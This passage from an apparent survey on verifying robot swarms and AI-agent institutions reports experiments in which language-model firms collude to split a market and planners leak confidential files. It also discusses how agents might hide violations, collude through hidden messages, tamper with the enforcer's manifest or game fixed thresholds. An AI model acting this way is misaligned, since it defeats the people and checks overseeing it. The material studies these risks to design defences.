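Here σ is the strategy, *G* is the set of acceptable outcomes, such as the victim receiving help, and ◇*G* means the system eventually reaches one of them. *B* is a limit, such as a maximum response time, and *p* is the required probability. The quantity to minimise may be time or the use of first responders.

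### The simulated evacuations

Lestingi and colleagues tested the strategies in 4,000 runs of IMPACT+, an evacuation simulator. In one setting, the crowd varied from 150 to 700 people and the number of first responders from 1 to 30. In the other, there were always 800 people and 9 responders. The table shows how much FormIDEAble's results differed from those of four alternatives.

| Alternative | Evacuation time, varied crowds | Evacuation time, 800 people | Responder calls, varied crowds | Responder calls, 800 people |
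|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | small | large | – | – |
| Always call a first responder | not significant | not significant | negligible | medium |
| Always ask a survivor | negligible | medium | – | – |
| IDEA | negligible | small | negligible | medium |

With so many runs, even negligible differences can be statistically significant. The method clearly helped when responders were scarce. In the crowd of 800, it got people out about as fast as calling a first responder every time, with fewer calls.

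Separate tests compared the solver's strategies with random choices. With five survivors, five victims and a limit on responder calls, the strategies used far fewer responders but were only about as likely as random choices to finish every rescue in time. In another test, one survivor could help one of two victims, one of them a child. The solver optimised the specified goal, as in the robot vacuum cleaner example, so when the goal was only to complete the task, the strategy did not consistently make the child's rescue more likely. When the goal put the child first, that probability rose substantially and the rescue took slightly longer.

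Computing a strategy took about 2.25 seconds on average for the largest cases and under half a second for one or two people.

### What the guarantee depends on

Lestingi and colleagues state that the guarantee holds under the assumptions encoded in the model, and one of those assumptions is that the predictor's probabilities are right. They leave the effect of prediction errors to future work, but a made-up case shows how it could arise. Suppose a survivor agrees to help with probability *h* and, if so, always helps in time. If the survivor refuses, the robot calls a first responder, who still arrives in time with probability *r*. The chance of timely help is

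$$P = h + (1-h)\,r.$$

If the predictor gives *h* = 0.9 and *r* is 0.5, then *P* is 0.95, which meets a requirement of 90%, and the robot asks the survivor. If the true value of *h* is 0.6, then *P* is only 0.8 and the strategy violates the requirement, even though the solver's calculation was correct. An error of ε in *h* changes *P* by (1 − *r*)ε, so errors matter most when there is no good fallback.

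Engineers could protect the guarantee by giving the solver a lower bound on *h*, as the warehouse controller does when it subtracts the estimator's maximum error from its distance. In this example the bound must be at least 0.8. They would need evidence that the bound holds for frightened people in a real fire, where data are scarce.

The simulations don't provide that justification. The model's predictions that help would arrive within the tighter of two time limits were right 93.2% of the time for the varied crowds and 96.7% for the crowd of 800. This is a fair test of the solver's model, because other researchers had developed the simulator. But the predictor had trained on 100 runs of the same simulator, so it was tested on the kind of simulated people it had learned from. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently, and plan to use data from real crowds.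 Even within the model, they only estimate the probability of safety, using statistical model checking.

The predictor may also omit an important factor, the robot's authority. It estimates whether a survivor identifies with the victim, but the Georgia Tech volunteers seem to have obeyed because the robot had authority. Following a robot to an exit is different from stopping to lift a stranger, but if authority affects both, *h* depends on how the robot looks and acts as well as on the survivor. The software can retrain the predictor when its accuracy falls, but only after the predictor has made enough mistakes for someone to notice.

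FormIDEAble puts its model of people in the environment and keeps the specification simple. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a 2020 research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, goes further by proposing that safety specifications themselves draw on models of human cognition and coordination. For example, a specification might require that a warehouse supervisor still catches at least 95% of unsafe routes after a month of working with the planner. Proving this would require a model of how attention declines when a system is nearly always right, and studies of over-reliance are not yet precise enough to provide one.

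## Models of swarms and large populations

A warehouse may run hundreds of robots. Verifying each one doesn't establish that the fleet will keep moving, because the robots might all obey their stopping rules and still end up waiting for one another in the same aisle.

State explosion makes exhaustive checking of a large group impossible, since even twenty agents with ten states each have 10²⁰ joint states. If it doesn't matter which agent is in which state, a model can record only how many agents are in each, which cuts the total to about 10 million. But with 1,000 agents, there are still about 3 × 10²¹ possible combinations of counts. Latella, Loreti and Massink (2013), in *On-the-fly Fast Mean-Field Model-Checking*, modelled a worm spreading among just eight computers with four states each. PRISM, an established model checker, took up to 217 seconds to check a single property of this model.

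A list of states also has to be complete. *Verification of Complex Adaptive Systems* (Bortolussi, Cabri and colleagues, 2015), a working-group report from the German computer-science centre Dagstuhl, points out that a group may acquire new states as it adapts and that agents may join or leave at any time. Some researchers therefore try to predict the group's behaviour directly, without following every member.

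### Formations that repair themselves

Diana Spears, who developed incremental re-verification for changing plans, also worked on swarms that behave like physical matter. In the design that Spears, Spears and colleagues (2004) describe in *Distributed, Physics-Based Control of Swarms of Vehicles*, each robot measures the distance and direction to its neighbours and moves as if a force acted between them. The force exists only in software. At distance *r* its size is

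$$F=\min\!\left(F_{\max},\ \frac{G}{r^{p}}\right),$$

where *G* sets the strength and *p* is usually 2. Robots closer than a chosen distance *R* repel each other, those between *R* and 1.5*R* attract each other, and those further apart have no effect. Six points at distance *R* from a central one can also be *R* from their neighbours, so the robots settle into a hexagonal grid. The original application was a swarm of tiny aircraft that would spread out and act as one large radar antenna.

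A settled formation has low potential energy, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl. A disturbance raises the energy, and the artificial forces then pull the robots back. Removing 50 of 99 simulated robots shrank the grid but preserved its structure.

Physics also makes it possible to predict some group behaviour with a formula. Two or more robots often share one grid point. They repel each other with force *F*ₘₐₓ, while the surrounding robots hold them in place with a combined force of 2√3 *G*/*R*ᵖ. The shared points should therefore break up when *G* falls below

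$$G_t=\frac{F_{\max}R^{p}}{2\sqrt3}.$$

For *R* = 50, *p* = 2 and *F*ₘₐₓ = 1, the formula gives a threshold of 722. Simulations with 200 robots gave an average of 687. Above the threshold the formation is stiff, and below it the robots flow around obstacles like a liquid. The formula doesn't include the number of robots, because each robot reacts only to those nearby.

In laboratory tests, seven real robots formed a hexagon ten times in a row, with gaps of 52 to 66 centimetres against a target of 58. They then moved in formation towards a window. Spears told MIRI that her group had also tested chain formations, surveillance, uniform coverage of an area and the search for the source of a chemical.

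Local rules don't always produce the right overall pattern. In simulations of square grids, which need two types of robot, the robots formed correct squares in patches that didn't line up. The average misalignment was 12.8 degrees, but it fell to 4.9 degrees when robots sharing a grid point could occasionally change type, which made some of them move to fill gaps elsewhere.

Spears accepts such imperfections. Her formations make the smallest local repair, which may not be the best one for the whole group. She calls this "satisficing", or settling for what is adequate, and argues that natural systems are often more robust because they are imperfect. The shared grid points are an example, because a swarm with one robot at each point would cover more ground but would have a hole if it lost any robot.

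She makes an exception for systems that need precise guarantees, such as the control of an aircraft's wing. For these, she suggests a physics-based controller with a monitor above it to enforce the strict requirements. Her swarms also need a monitor. The simulated robots are points without size, so the model doesn't represent collisions, and Spears and colleagues say that any guarantee against them requires a separate model. A formation recovers by itself from a weak gust of wind but needs monitoring and steering if a gust distorts its outline. In the warehouse, artificial forces could spread the robots across the aisles while a runtime guard on each robot enforced its stopping distance.

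### NASA's thousand spacecraft

NASA studied a much larger swarm for a concept mission called ANTS, the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm. It would send 1,000 spacecraft weighing about a kilogram each to the asteroid belt, where planners expected to lose 60 to 70% of them. Most would be workers with one scientific instrument each. Rulers would choose targets, and messengers would relay data. Because a signal could take more than 40 minutes to travel to Earth and back, the swarm would have to reorganise itself, for example by promoting a worker to replace a lost ruler.

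In *Experiences applying Formal Approaches in the Development of Swarm-Based Space Exploration Systems*, Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues looked for a way to verify a swarm-based space mission. They considered simulation insufficient because a dangerous behaviour might never appear in the simulated runs. Their survey initially found only two formal methods already used to analyse the collective behaviour of swarms. They thought one of these, Spears's artificial physics, was very promising, but they did not try it because it was new and would have required translating between physics and software.

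WSCCS is a notation that gives each action a probability and a priority. It was tried, along with three other methods, on sample specifications, mainly of a ruler.

| Method | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| CSP | finds timing errors in messages between spacecraft | cannot evaluate the swarm's collective behaviour |
| WSCCS | predicts how often each action occurs | has no lasting memory of the mission's goals |
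| X-Machines | tracks goals and knowledge as they change | predicts little about behaviour |
| Unity Logic | supports simple reasoning about states | cannot easily express abstract ideas such as goals |

With WSCCS, the team calculated that a ruler would eventually spend a third of its time communicating, a third reasoning and a third processing data. This result is modest because it describes one spacecraft out of 1,000 and depends on the frequencies the team assigned to the ruler's actions.

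The team concluded that none of the four methods was enough alone. In *Requirements of an Integrated Formal Method for Intelligent Swarms*, Hinchey, Rash and colleagues use each method to describe a different aspect of the spacecraft and cross-reference the descriptions. They lacked the budget and time to integrate the methods more tightly. The project produced specifications and a plan for a better method, but no proof about the swarm as a whole.

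### Equations for a whole population

*Mean-field approximation* replaces the individual agents with equations for the share of them in each state. In a simple model of the warehouse, each robot is either moving or blocked, and *x* is the share that are blocked. Every minute, a blocked robot gets free with probability 0.3. A moving robot becomes blocked with probability 0.05 + 0.2*x*, which grows with *x* because blocked robots get in the way of others. The share in the next minute is then

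$$x_{t+1}=x_t+(0.05+0.2x_t)(1-x_t)-0.3x_t.$$

If no robots are blocked at first, the blocked share rises to 5%, 9% and 13% over the first three minutes and levels off at 25%, where as many robots get free as become blocked. It never passes 25%, because the right-hand side of the equation is at most 25% whenever *xₜ* is. This bound is an inductive invariant, as in the braking proof, so the equation satisfies the specification "never more than 30% of the robots are blocked".

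The share of blocked robots in a real fleet fluctuates around this prediction. If chance affects each robot separately, the typical deviation is roughly a constant divided by √*N*, where *N* is the number of robots and the constant depends on the model. Here the constant is about a half, so the deviation is about 5 percentage points for 100 robots and half a point for 10,000. The larger fleet would practically never have more than 30% of its robots blocked, but the smaller one would exceed that limit in roughly one minute out of seven, even though the equation satisfies the specification.

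A mean-field check is not sound for a finite group, because the theorem behind it describes what happens as the population grows to infinity. The theorem, proved by Thomas Kurtz, states that the largest gap between the actual shares and the equation's solution over any fixed period tends to zero in that limit. Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi (2017), in *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations*, therefore limit their specifications to fixed periods. They also account for random fluctuations approximately, so they can estimate how likely a group is to meet its specification. For example, they can estimate whether, with at least 80% probability, no more than a third of the computers in a network will catch a worm twice within a set time.

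The same approach can be used to analyze a single agent. In a large population, the others affect an agent only through the shares, so FlyFast, a tool built by Latella and colleagues, follows one agent together with the shares. It can check how likely a particular computer is to become infected within a given number of steps, and its running time doesn't depend on the number of computers. *On Formal Methods for Collective Adaptive System Engineering* (2016) mentions bike-sharing schemes as another application.

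These methods suit requirements about congestion or capacity better than a rule that no robot may ever hit a person. An error of half a percent may be too small to matter for traffic, but in a swarm of 10,000 it amounts to 50 robots and could hide many collisions, so each robot still needs its own safeguard.

### Medium-sized and unevenly connected groups

*The Mean Drift* (2017) describes "middle-sized systems" that have too many states to list but too few agents for accurate approximation. The simple equations become less accurate for populations in the hundreds, which would include many warehouse fleets. Engineers can simulate such a fleet many times instead, but this takes a lot of computation, according to the Dagstuhl report by Bortolussi and colleagues, which also describes mean-field methods as "still in their infancy".

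The equation for blocked robots also assumes that each robot is equally likely to meet any other. *Mean-field Approximations for Stochastic Population Processes with Heterogeneous Interactions* (2021) proves that this simplification can remain accurate when agents interact unevenly, provided the network of interactions has a large *spectral gap*, which roughly means that no part of the network is nearly cut off from the rest. If one narrow door connects two halls of the warehouse, the gap is small and the theorem does not guarantee that the simplification is accurate. One hall could be jammed while the other is empty, and the average would not describe either hall.

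The Dagstuhl group suggests stating requirements for changing populations as proportions, because a limit of "30 blocked robots" means something different when the fleet doubles. It also proposes checking the adaptation itself, including how quickly a system settles after a change and whether it keeps switching between two arrangements. The group leaves open how to derive guarantees about a whole system from guarantees about its parts, and how to verify a system whose structure is partly unknown.

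### When the agents learn

Mean-field equations treat agents in the same state as interchangeable, but learning can make those agents differ. Rouff and colleagues note that members of a swarm may start out identical but learn different things in different surroundings, and even develop different goals. The equations can handle a few types of agent by tracking the share of each type in each state. But if every robot learns different habits from the aisles it works in, each robot becomes a separate type, and there is no longer a large group to average over.

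The equations also assume that an agent's next step depends only on its current state and the share of agents in each state. Engineers can include memory by adding past states to the current one, but the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. A robot with ten states whose choices depend on the last four has up to 10,000 possible histories. With only 100 robots, nearly all of those histories would have a share of zero, and the average would predict little. Robots that recognise one another are even harder to model. If a robot gives way only to those that gave way to it before, the model has to track relationships between individual robots, and perhaps rules and sanctions too.

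Shared updates create the most serious problem, because they remove the independence that makes large groups predictable. If each of 10,000 robots had a separate 1% chance of developing a fault, about 100 would be faulty, give or take 10. If instead the whole fleet receives one nightly update with a 1% chance of containing the fault, the average is still 100 faulty robots per night, but on most nights none are faulty and on the others all 10,000 are.

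Even a weak connection between robots matters. If σ is the standard deviation for one robot and ρ is the correlation between any two, the standard deviation of the fleet's average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}}.$$

With a correlation of just 0.01, a fleet of 10,000 robots fluctuates about as much as 100 independent robots would, and adding more robots barely reduces the fluctuation.

Engineers can solve part of this problem by rechecking the equations for each update. Suppose a new planner makes robots follow one another more closely, and the 0.2 in the blocking probability becomes 0.4. The share of blocked robots then climbs to about 42%, above the 30% limit, even if each robot delivers faster when tested alone. Hinchey and colleagues warn that a change to one component can have unforeseen consequences for the whole system. Solving the new equation takes almost no time, but engineers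 can discover that the number has risen to 0.4 only by running robots with the new planner in traffic, or in a simulation that reproduces traffic accurately.

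## Norms and institutions for groups of artificial agents

Engineers who can set traffic rules for robots have less need to predict how the robots will behave. Some researchers argue that a group's safety depends more on its rules and how well they are enforced than on the inner workings of each member.

### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers a planned building at Stanford with about 100 mobile robots, programmed by many different people. No single programmer could control all the robots, and if they negotiated over every conflict, they might have to negotiate at every step. The paper proposes *social laws*, restrictions that every robot obeys, such as keeping to the right.

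Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (*a*, φ), each of which forbids action *a* in any state where φ is true. The designer also chooses some *focal states* that robots may need to travel between. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states, a law-abiding robot has a plan that is guaranteed to take it from one to the other as long as the other robots also obey the law.

Suppose two aisles, each one robot wide, connect the loading dock to the shelves. Without a law, a robot in either aisle may meet another coming the other way, so no plan is certain to work. A law against all movement would prevent collisions, but robots could no longer travel between the dock and the shelves. A useful law would reserve one aisle for travel to the shelves and the other for travel back, and forbid stopping in either (assuming there is room to wait at both ends).

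Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out laws for *m* robots on an *n* by *n* grid. Their first law is for robots that can't sense one another. Every robot follows the same loop through all the cells, advancing one cell at every step. The gaps between the robots never change, so they never collide. But on a 100 by 100 grid, a robot may need 9,999 steps to reach the cell just behind it.

The second law requires robots to sense the cells next to them. It divides the grid into square blocks, 2*m* cells wide, separated by one-way streets that alternate in direction. The first robot to reach a junction goes first. To visit a cell inside a block, a robot enters at a fixed point, drives along one row, waits, and then crosses to another fixed point by any route of exactly 4*m* − 2 steps. Since this is the shortest possible distance, each step brings the robot one cell closer to that point. If two robots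 are crossing, the one that started first is always closer to that point, so they can't be in the same cell even if their routes intersect.

On a large grid with few enough robots, this law guarantees that a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n* steps. A trip of *n* steps can therefore take up to about three times as long. Neither guarantee depends on how a robot plans its route, so a learned planner can keep changing as long as a runtime guard on each robot blocks illegal moves.

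Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, like finding a violation in a ReLU network. Both proofs encode a logic puzzle in the problem. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's proof, a robot has to pass through one stage for each clause of the puzzle. It can use the action "*x*" to pass a stage only if the law forbids the action "not-*x*", so any law that lets the robot reach the end also solves the puzzle. The problem becomes tractable if a robot's state splits into a few components, such as position and arm angle, and only a few laws affect each one. Designers need to solve it again only if the robots' abilities change.

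These guarantees depend on every robot obeying the laws. Under the first law, a robot that stops will be hit by the one behind, which can't sense it. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open the question of how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents.

### Institutions as software

*Normative multi-agent systems* represent norms as explicit data, so that software can check agents' actions against them. One type, the *electronic institution*, is a program through which all the agents have to interact. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes one designed for agents written by different people, which may be selfish or even fraudulent.

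The designer specifies *roles*, such as buyer and seller, and *scenes*, such as an auction. Each scene is a graph that shows which role may send which message at each stage. Agents never contact one another directly. AMELI checks every message against the graph and passes on only those the rules permit. It also records obligations, such as a winning bidder's duty to pay, and removes them once fulfilled. Giving a duty to a particular agent may help reduce *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to act less because others could act.

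A scene is a finite graph, so a model checker can examine it before anyone has written the agents. In *Model Checking Electronic Institutions*, Huget, Esteva and colleagues demonstrated this on a model of the fish market in Blanes, Spain. In one scene, a buyer asks to join the auction and an official accepts or refuses. The buyer may then ask again, until the official closes the scene. The specification requires that a clean exit be possible from every stage. For each stage, the model checker tests the claim that no such exit exists, and any counterexample it finds is a way out.

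This check covers every sequence of messages the rules allow, so it doesn't need the agents' code. But it can't show that an agent will take the exit, because a buyer could keep asking for admission forever.

Viganò and Colombetti, in *Symbolic Model Checking of Institutions*, noted that there had been little work on formally guaranteeing that a system of norms has the properties its designers want. In related work, they extended a modelling language so that engineers could also check how effective norms and sanctions are. They found that *regimentation*, which means making violations impossible, is not always viable. AMELI can refuse a forbidden bid, for example, but it can't make a buyer pay, because blocking messages can't bring about a required action. The same limit applies to Ray's rule that a confirmation must follow every payment.

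A system can instead detect violations and penalise them. Fornara and Colombetti, in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, argue that open systems need sanctions because autonomous agents may not comply. But when agents can break a rule, its effect depends on how they respond to the penalty, which cannot be established by checking the rules alone.

### Institutional AI

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to language-model agents in *Institutional AI*. They worry that a model may learn goals its developers didn't intend and hide them during tests, and that agents that are harmless separately may collude. They propose changing what the agents gain or lose by their actions, rather than changing the agents' goals.

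Pierucci and colleagues write rules in a grammar that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom developed for human institutions. A complete rule states whom it covers, what it requires, permits or forbids, under what conditions, and what happens if it is broken (the "or else"). A rule without the last part is only a norm. They argue that an instruction in a model's prompt is such a norm, and that a capable agent may ignore it when it would benefit from doing so.

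The "or else" is a *governance graph*. Its nodes are an agent's possible standings, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and its arrows show what moves an agent from one to another, including ways back to good standing. A public file called the manifest contains the graph and the rules. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in publicly observable behaviour, and another called the Controller applies the penalties in the manifest.

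According to Pierucci and colleagues, this makes verification much easier. Verifying 100 agents directly requires considering each agent and all 4,950 pairs, whereas the graph stays the same however many agents join. Verifiers would have to confirm that the graph covers the relevant behaviour, that its transitions happen when they should, and that penalties exceed the gains from breaking the rules.

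The last condition depends on more than the graph, because what agents can gain varies with the market and its members. New members may therefore make an old fine too small. A model checker could confirm that no agent is ever suspended without a warning, but someone would still have to estimate what the agents stand to gain.

### Fines in a simulated market

In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the framework on two firms, each run by a language model. The firms sold the same two products in a *Cournot market*, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and total output determines the price. The models couldn't communicate with each other, but they saw the results of up to 30 previous rounds and kept notes.

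The experiment builds on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, whose figures show why firms might collude. Two firms can sell the same two products, and the price of each product is 100 − *Q*/2 dollars, where *Q* is the total number of units sold. Each firm can make one product for $40 per unit and the other for $50, and each is cheaper at a different product. If both compete, each sells about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, at $63.33, and earns about $1,444 per round. If each sells only its cheaper product, it sells 60 units at $70 and earns $1,800. Dividing the market earns each firm about $356 more per round, while buyers pay higher prices.

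Let Δπ be this gain, *p* the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, and *S* the expected size of the penalty. Collusion doesn't pay if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of the round's profit, or $630 for a colluding firm with these figures. If that were the only penalty, the Controller would have to impose it in at least 56% of colluding rounds. Repeat offenders paid 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, and it would be enough to impose those fines in 26% and 20% of colluding rounds, respectively.

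Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes: no governance, a written ban on collusion in each firm's prompt, and the full institution. Under the full institution, the Oracle used fixed formulas rather than a language model to check for market division and coordinated changes in output. They ran each regime 90 times, with three models playing against themselves and against each other. They scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms had divided the market than competing firms would.

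| | No governance | Written ban | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The institution lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The written ban had little overall effect, and the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two firms run by GPT-5 Mini. The institution intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total, so it did not act only as a deterrent.

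The comparison somewhat favours the institution. The researchers chose its fines and other settings after a series of trial runs, while the ban was a single fixed text. The institution also sent the firms notices every round about their standing and the penalties they faced, so the results don't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

The score covers only one kind of collusion. If both firms sold 27.5 units of each product, the price would rise to $72.50, higher than in a divided market, and each firm would earn about $1,512, more than by competing. Yet the score would be 0, because neither firm specialises. The Oracle also checks for suspiciously similar output, so it might detect this strategy, and there is no sign that the models tried it. The fall in profits under the institution doesn't show whether they did, because fines caused part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov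 and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and they leave formal verification of governance graphs to future work.

### The POLIS experiments

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports 5,280 simulated episodes from a research programme called POLIS. In the main study, a language model plans a task for one organisation, Alpha, using a confidential file. It can give the work to a specialist inside Alpha or to one at another organisation, Beta. The file may not go to Beta unless the transfer is approved or its sensitive content is removed with authorisation.

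The study compared six regimes, each with 384 episodes divided equally among four models. Using Beta's specialist always earned 10 points, or 9 with approval. The reward for staying inside Alpha fell from 10 to 8, 5 and 2 across four versions of each task. With no rule in place, violations rose from 0% to 20.8% as this reward fell.

| Regime | Violations | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
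| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief instruction | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed instruction | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed instruction, with the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the original permission and any authorised changes | 0 | 367 |

The two regimes without violations worked differently. Under the detailed instruction, the models never attempted a forbidden action. Under the second guard, they attempted forbidden actions in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked them each time. The planner could then try something else, and it finished the task safely in 44 of those episodes.

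The two results of zero violations also differ as evidence. The second guard could not fail within the simulation because it relied on the same original rule that the simulator used to define a violation. The result for the instruction is an observation about four models. The true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%, and other models or tasks might give a different result.

All 22 violations under the first guard occurred in one type of scenario, where the permission the guard checked could stop matching the original restriction. The guard applied its rule correctly to a wrong record, like the warehouse guard with a faulty distance sensor. In general, a guard is reliable only if the record it checks is accurate. Of the four models, DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations, and two had none.

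A written rule worked perfectly here and hardly at all in the market, possibly because obeying meant giving up less here. A planner that asked for approval gave up one point out of ten, whereas competing firms gave up about a fifth of what they could earn by dividing the market. The file rule was also more concrete, while a firm that concentrates on its cheaper product may not recognise this as collusion. Because the two experiments used different models, neither explanation is certain.

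Despite the paper's title, most of its episodes are weak evidence about groups. In 4,320 of the 5,280, only the planner made decisions, and the simulator completed the task as soon as a capable specialist received it. In the other 960, four agents each requested a share of 100 units of computing power, and in some of these a rule capped each request at 30. When the agents were told to maximise the welfare of the whole group, those that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 256 cases if they didn't know the cap, and in 16 of 256 if they did. The cap was equally strict in both conditions, so publishing a limit can by itself change what agents ask for. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced these excess requests to zero.

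### Agents that evade or change the enforcer

The firms in the simulated market could only choose quantities. They could not edit the manifest, delete a fine or trade elsewhere. Critics can object that a more capable agent might do all three, and that rules bind only agents too weak to escape them. If so, safety still depends on what the agents are able and inclined to do, and the institutional approach was supposed to remove that dependence.

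One safeguard is to prevent the agents from tampering with the enforcer. AMELI does this by handling every message itself. In the market experiment, the manifest had a cryptographic fingerprint, and the Controller recorded each penalty in an append-only log. A fingerprint doesn't stop someone from altering the file, and it reveals the change only if someone else compares the two versions. An agent that could alter the manifest and replace the Controller could ignore the rules until somebody intervened.

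An agent can evade penalties without tampering by hiding its violations. This lowers *p* in the deterrence condition, and if *p* halves, the penalty must double. But penalties are limited. If the largest is a round's whole profit of $1,800, collusion worth $356 is profitable once the chance of a penalty falls below 20%. Agents might also collude through hidden messages. The Oracle partly avoids this problem by judging public results instead of conversations, so a secret agreement helps the firms only if its effects also go undetected.

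An agent with a bad record might come back under a new name. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose work on economies of AI agents influenced Institutional AI, propose permanent cryptographic identities. These would help with fines and suspensions, but sanctions imposed after a violation can't make a leaked file confidential again or undo an injury. Rules about irreversible harms therefore need a guard that acts beforehand.

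Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to attack governance graphs to find loopholes, such as cycles that an agent can repeat without penalty. Warnings in the market experiment carried no fine and eventually expired, so a firm might collude until it received a warning, stop until the warning expired, and start again. A model checker can find such a cycle in the graph, but only an experiment or a model of the agents can show whether they would use it.

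Another reply is to combine rules that agents accept with enforcement that doesn't depend on their acceptance. In POLIS, the detailed instruction prevented attempts, and the better guard stopped the attempts that occurred without that instruction. None of the six regimes used both, so their joint effect is unknown. But a guard that rarely has to act gives agents fewer chances to find its weaknesses.

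Engineers could also verify the enforcer, which is ordinary code and far smaller than the models it governs. The resulting theorem would assume that agents can affect the world only through the institution. This assumption is plausible for bidders whose every message passes through AMELI, but much harder to justify for agents that can write and run their own programs on internet-connected computers.

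## Whether impossibility theorems rule out safety proofs

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This limit also applies to the programs that AI agents write and run. Several researchers have argued from Turing's theorem, or from related ones, that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe.

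### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which reached a journal in 2021, turn the halting problem into a question about safety. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and build an agent that

1. runs *T* on *I*, without any contact with the outside world, and then
2. harms someone.

The agent reaches step 2 only if *T* stops. A test that always distinguished harmful agents from harmless ones would solve the halting problem, so no such test exists. For example, if *T* searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers, certifying the agent as harmless would require proving the conjecture.

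Henry Rice proved a more general theorem in 1953. It covers any property of what programs compute (as opposed to the text of their code) that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. "Never harms anyone" is one example of such a property.

Safety is just as hard to prove for a controller that must answer many times a second and can't wait for *T* to finish, if its memory is unlimited. An agent can answer on time while running one more step of *T* in each control cycle, then do harm once *T* has stopped. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring AI models to always stop after finitely many steps. With a known limit on the steps and a finite list of inputs, a checker could run every case. Guaranteeing that the model eventually stops is not enough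 if the inputs are unlimited, because an agent could run *T* for *n* steps on the *n*th input.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, gives a version for agents that act and perceive in cycles. A *history* lists everything the agent has done and perceived so far, and a rulebook is a set *G* of acceptable histories, for example those in which the warehouse robot is never moving when it touches someone. Jilk assumes that the rulebook forbids something, and that an agent with an acceptable history always has an acceptable next action. By Rice's theorem, no program can then decide for every agent whether its history will always stay in *G*.

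### Why engineers can still prove things

These theorems rule out a procedure that always answers, is never wrong and handles every possible program. Engineers don't need such a procedure because they choose which program to build. A sound checker may reject a safe program that it can't prove safe, and the engineers can then write a different one.

They can also change the system instead of analysing it. A guard that blocks the harmful action makes the combined system provably safe, even if nobody knows whether *T* stops. Jilk suggests a verified guard of this type, a "deontological governor", and agrees that the theorem doesn't exclude a proof about a particular agent.

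In 2016 Jilk expected that proving every new version would be extremely laborious without a breakthrough in theorem proving. AI agents have since made such proofs much less laborious for ordinary code, as the xv6 project showed. Jilk also wants people to stop using "language of certainty" about the safety of general AI. That conclusion depends mainly on the difficulty of predicting physical and social consequences, which is a separate problem from computability.

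Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result and propose building systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. A program could list every system that engineers can build this way. The theorem doesn't determine how capable those systems would be.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that proofs about restricted classes of programs can't help with a superintelligence, because it would use a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. But seL4 and xv6 are both written in C, which can also express any program, and both can run whatever programs their users install. Their developers still proved important facts about them. A theorem can hold for every program a system might run if the system limits what those programs can do.

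Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly, requiring a control strategy to stop a program if it would do harm and allow it otherwise. A strategy that sometimes blocks a harmless action fails this definition even if nobody gets hurt. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much useful work a cautious strategy would have to block.

*Busy beavers* illustrate how hard the problem is. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general procedure can identify one. In 2016, the five-state busy beaver was still unknown because about 40 programs remained unresolved. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them in 2024 and checked the proof by computer. People solved this case even though the general problem is undecidable.

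### Updates that defeat the checker

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply the same mathematics to automatic gates for updates. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and an update is an improvement if it outputs 1. Let *V* be a gate that always accepts or rejects. Someone can then write an update *q* that runs the gate on its own code and does the opposite of what the gate expects:

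$$q \text{ outputs } \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V \text{ accepts } q,\\ 1 & \text{if } V \text{ rejects } q.\end{cases}$$

If *V* accepts *q*, it has accepted a program that is no better, and if it rejects *q*, it has rejected an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Moser and colleagues have also formalised their main theorems in the proof language Lean.

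Randomizing the gate's decisions doesn't help. If a gate's error rate is never above one third, an ordinary program can try every sequence of coin flips, calculate the chance of acceptance and round it to a yes or no. That would give a perfect gate, which is impossible. Hiding the gate's code makes *q* harder to write, but *q* still exists. The theorems are about programs, so they don't cover human reviewers, but that is no evidence that people would make fewer mistakes.

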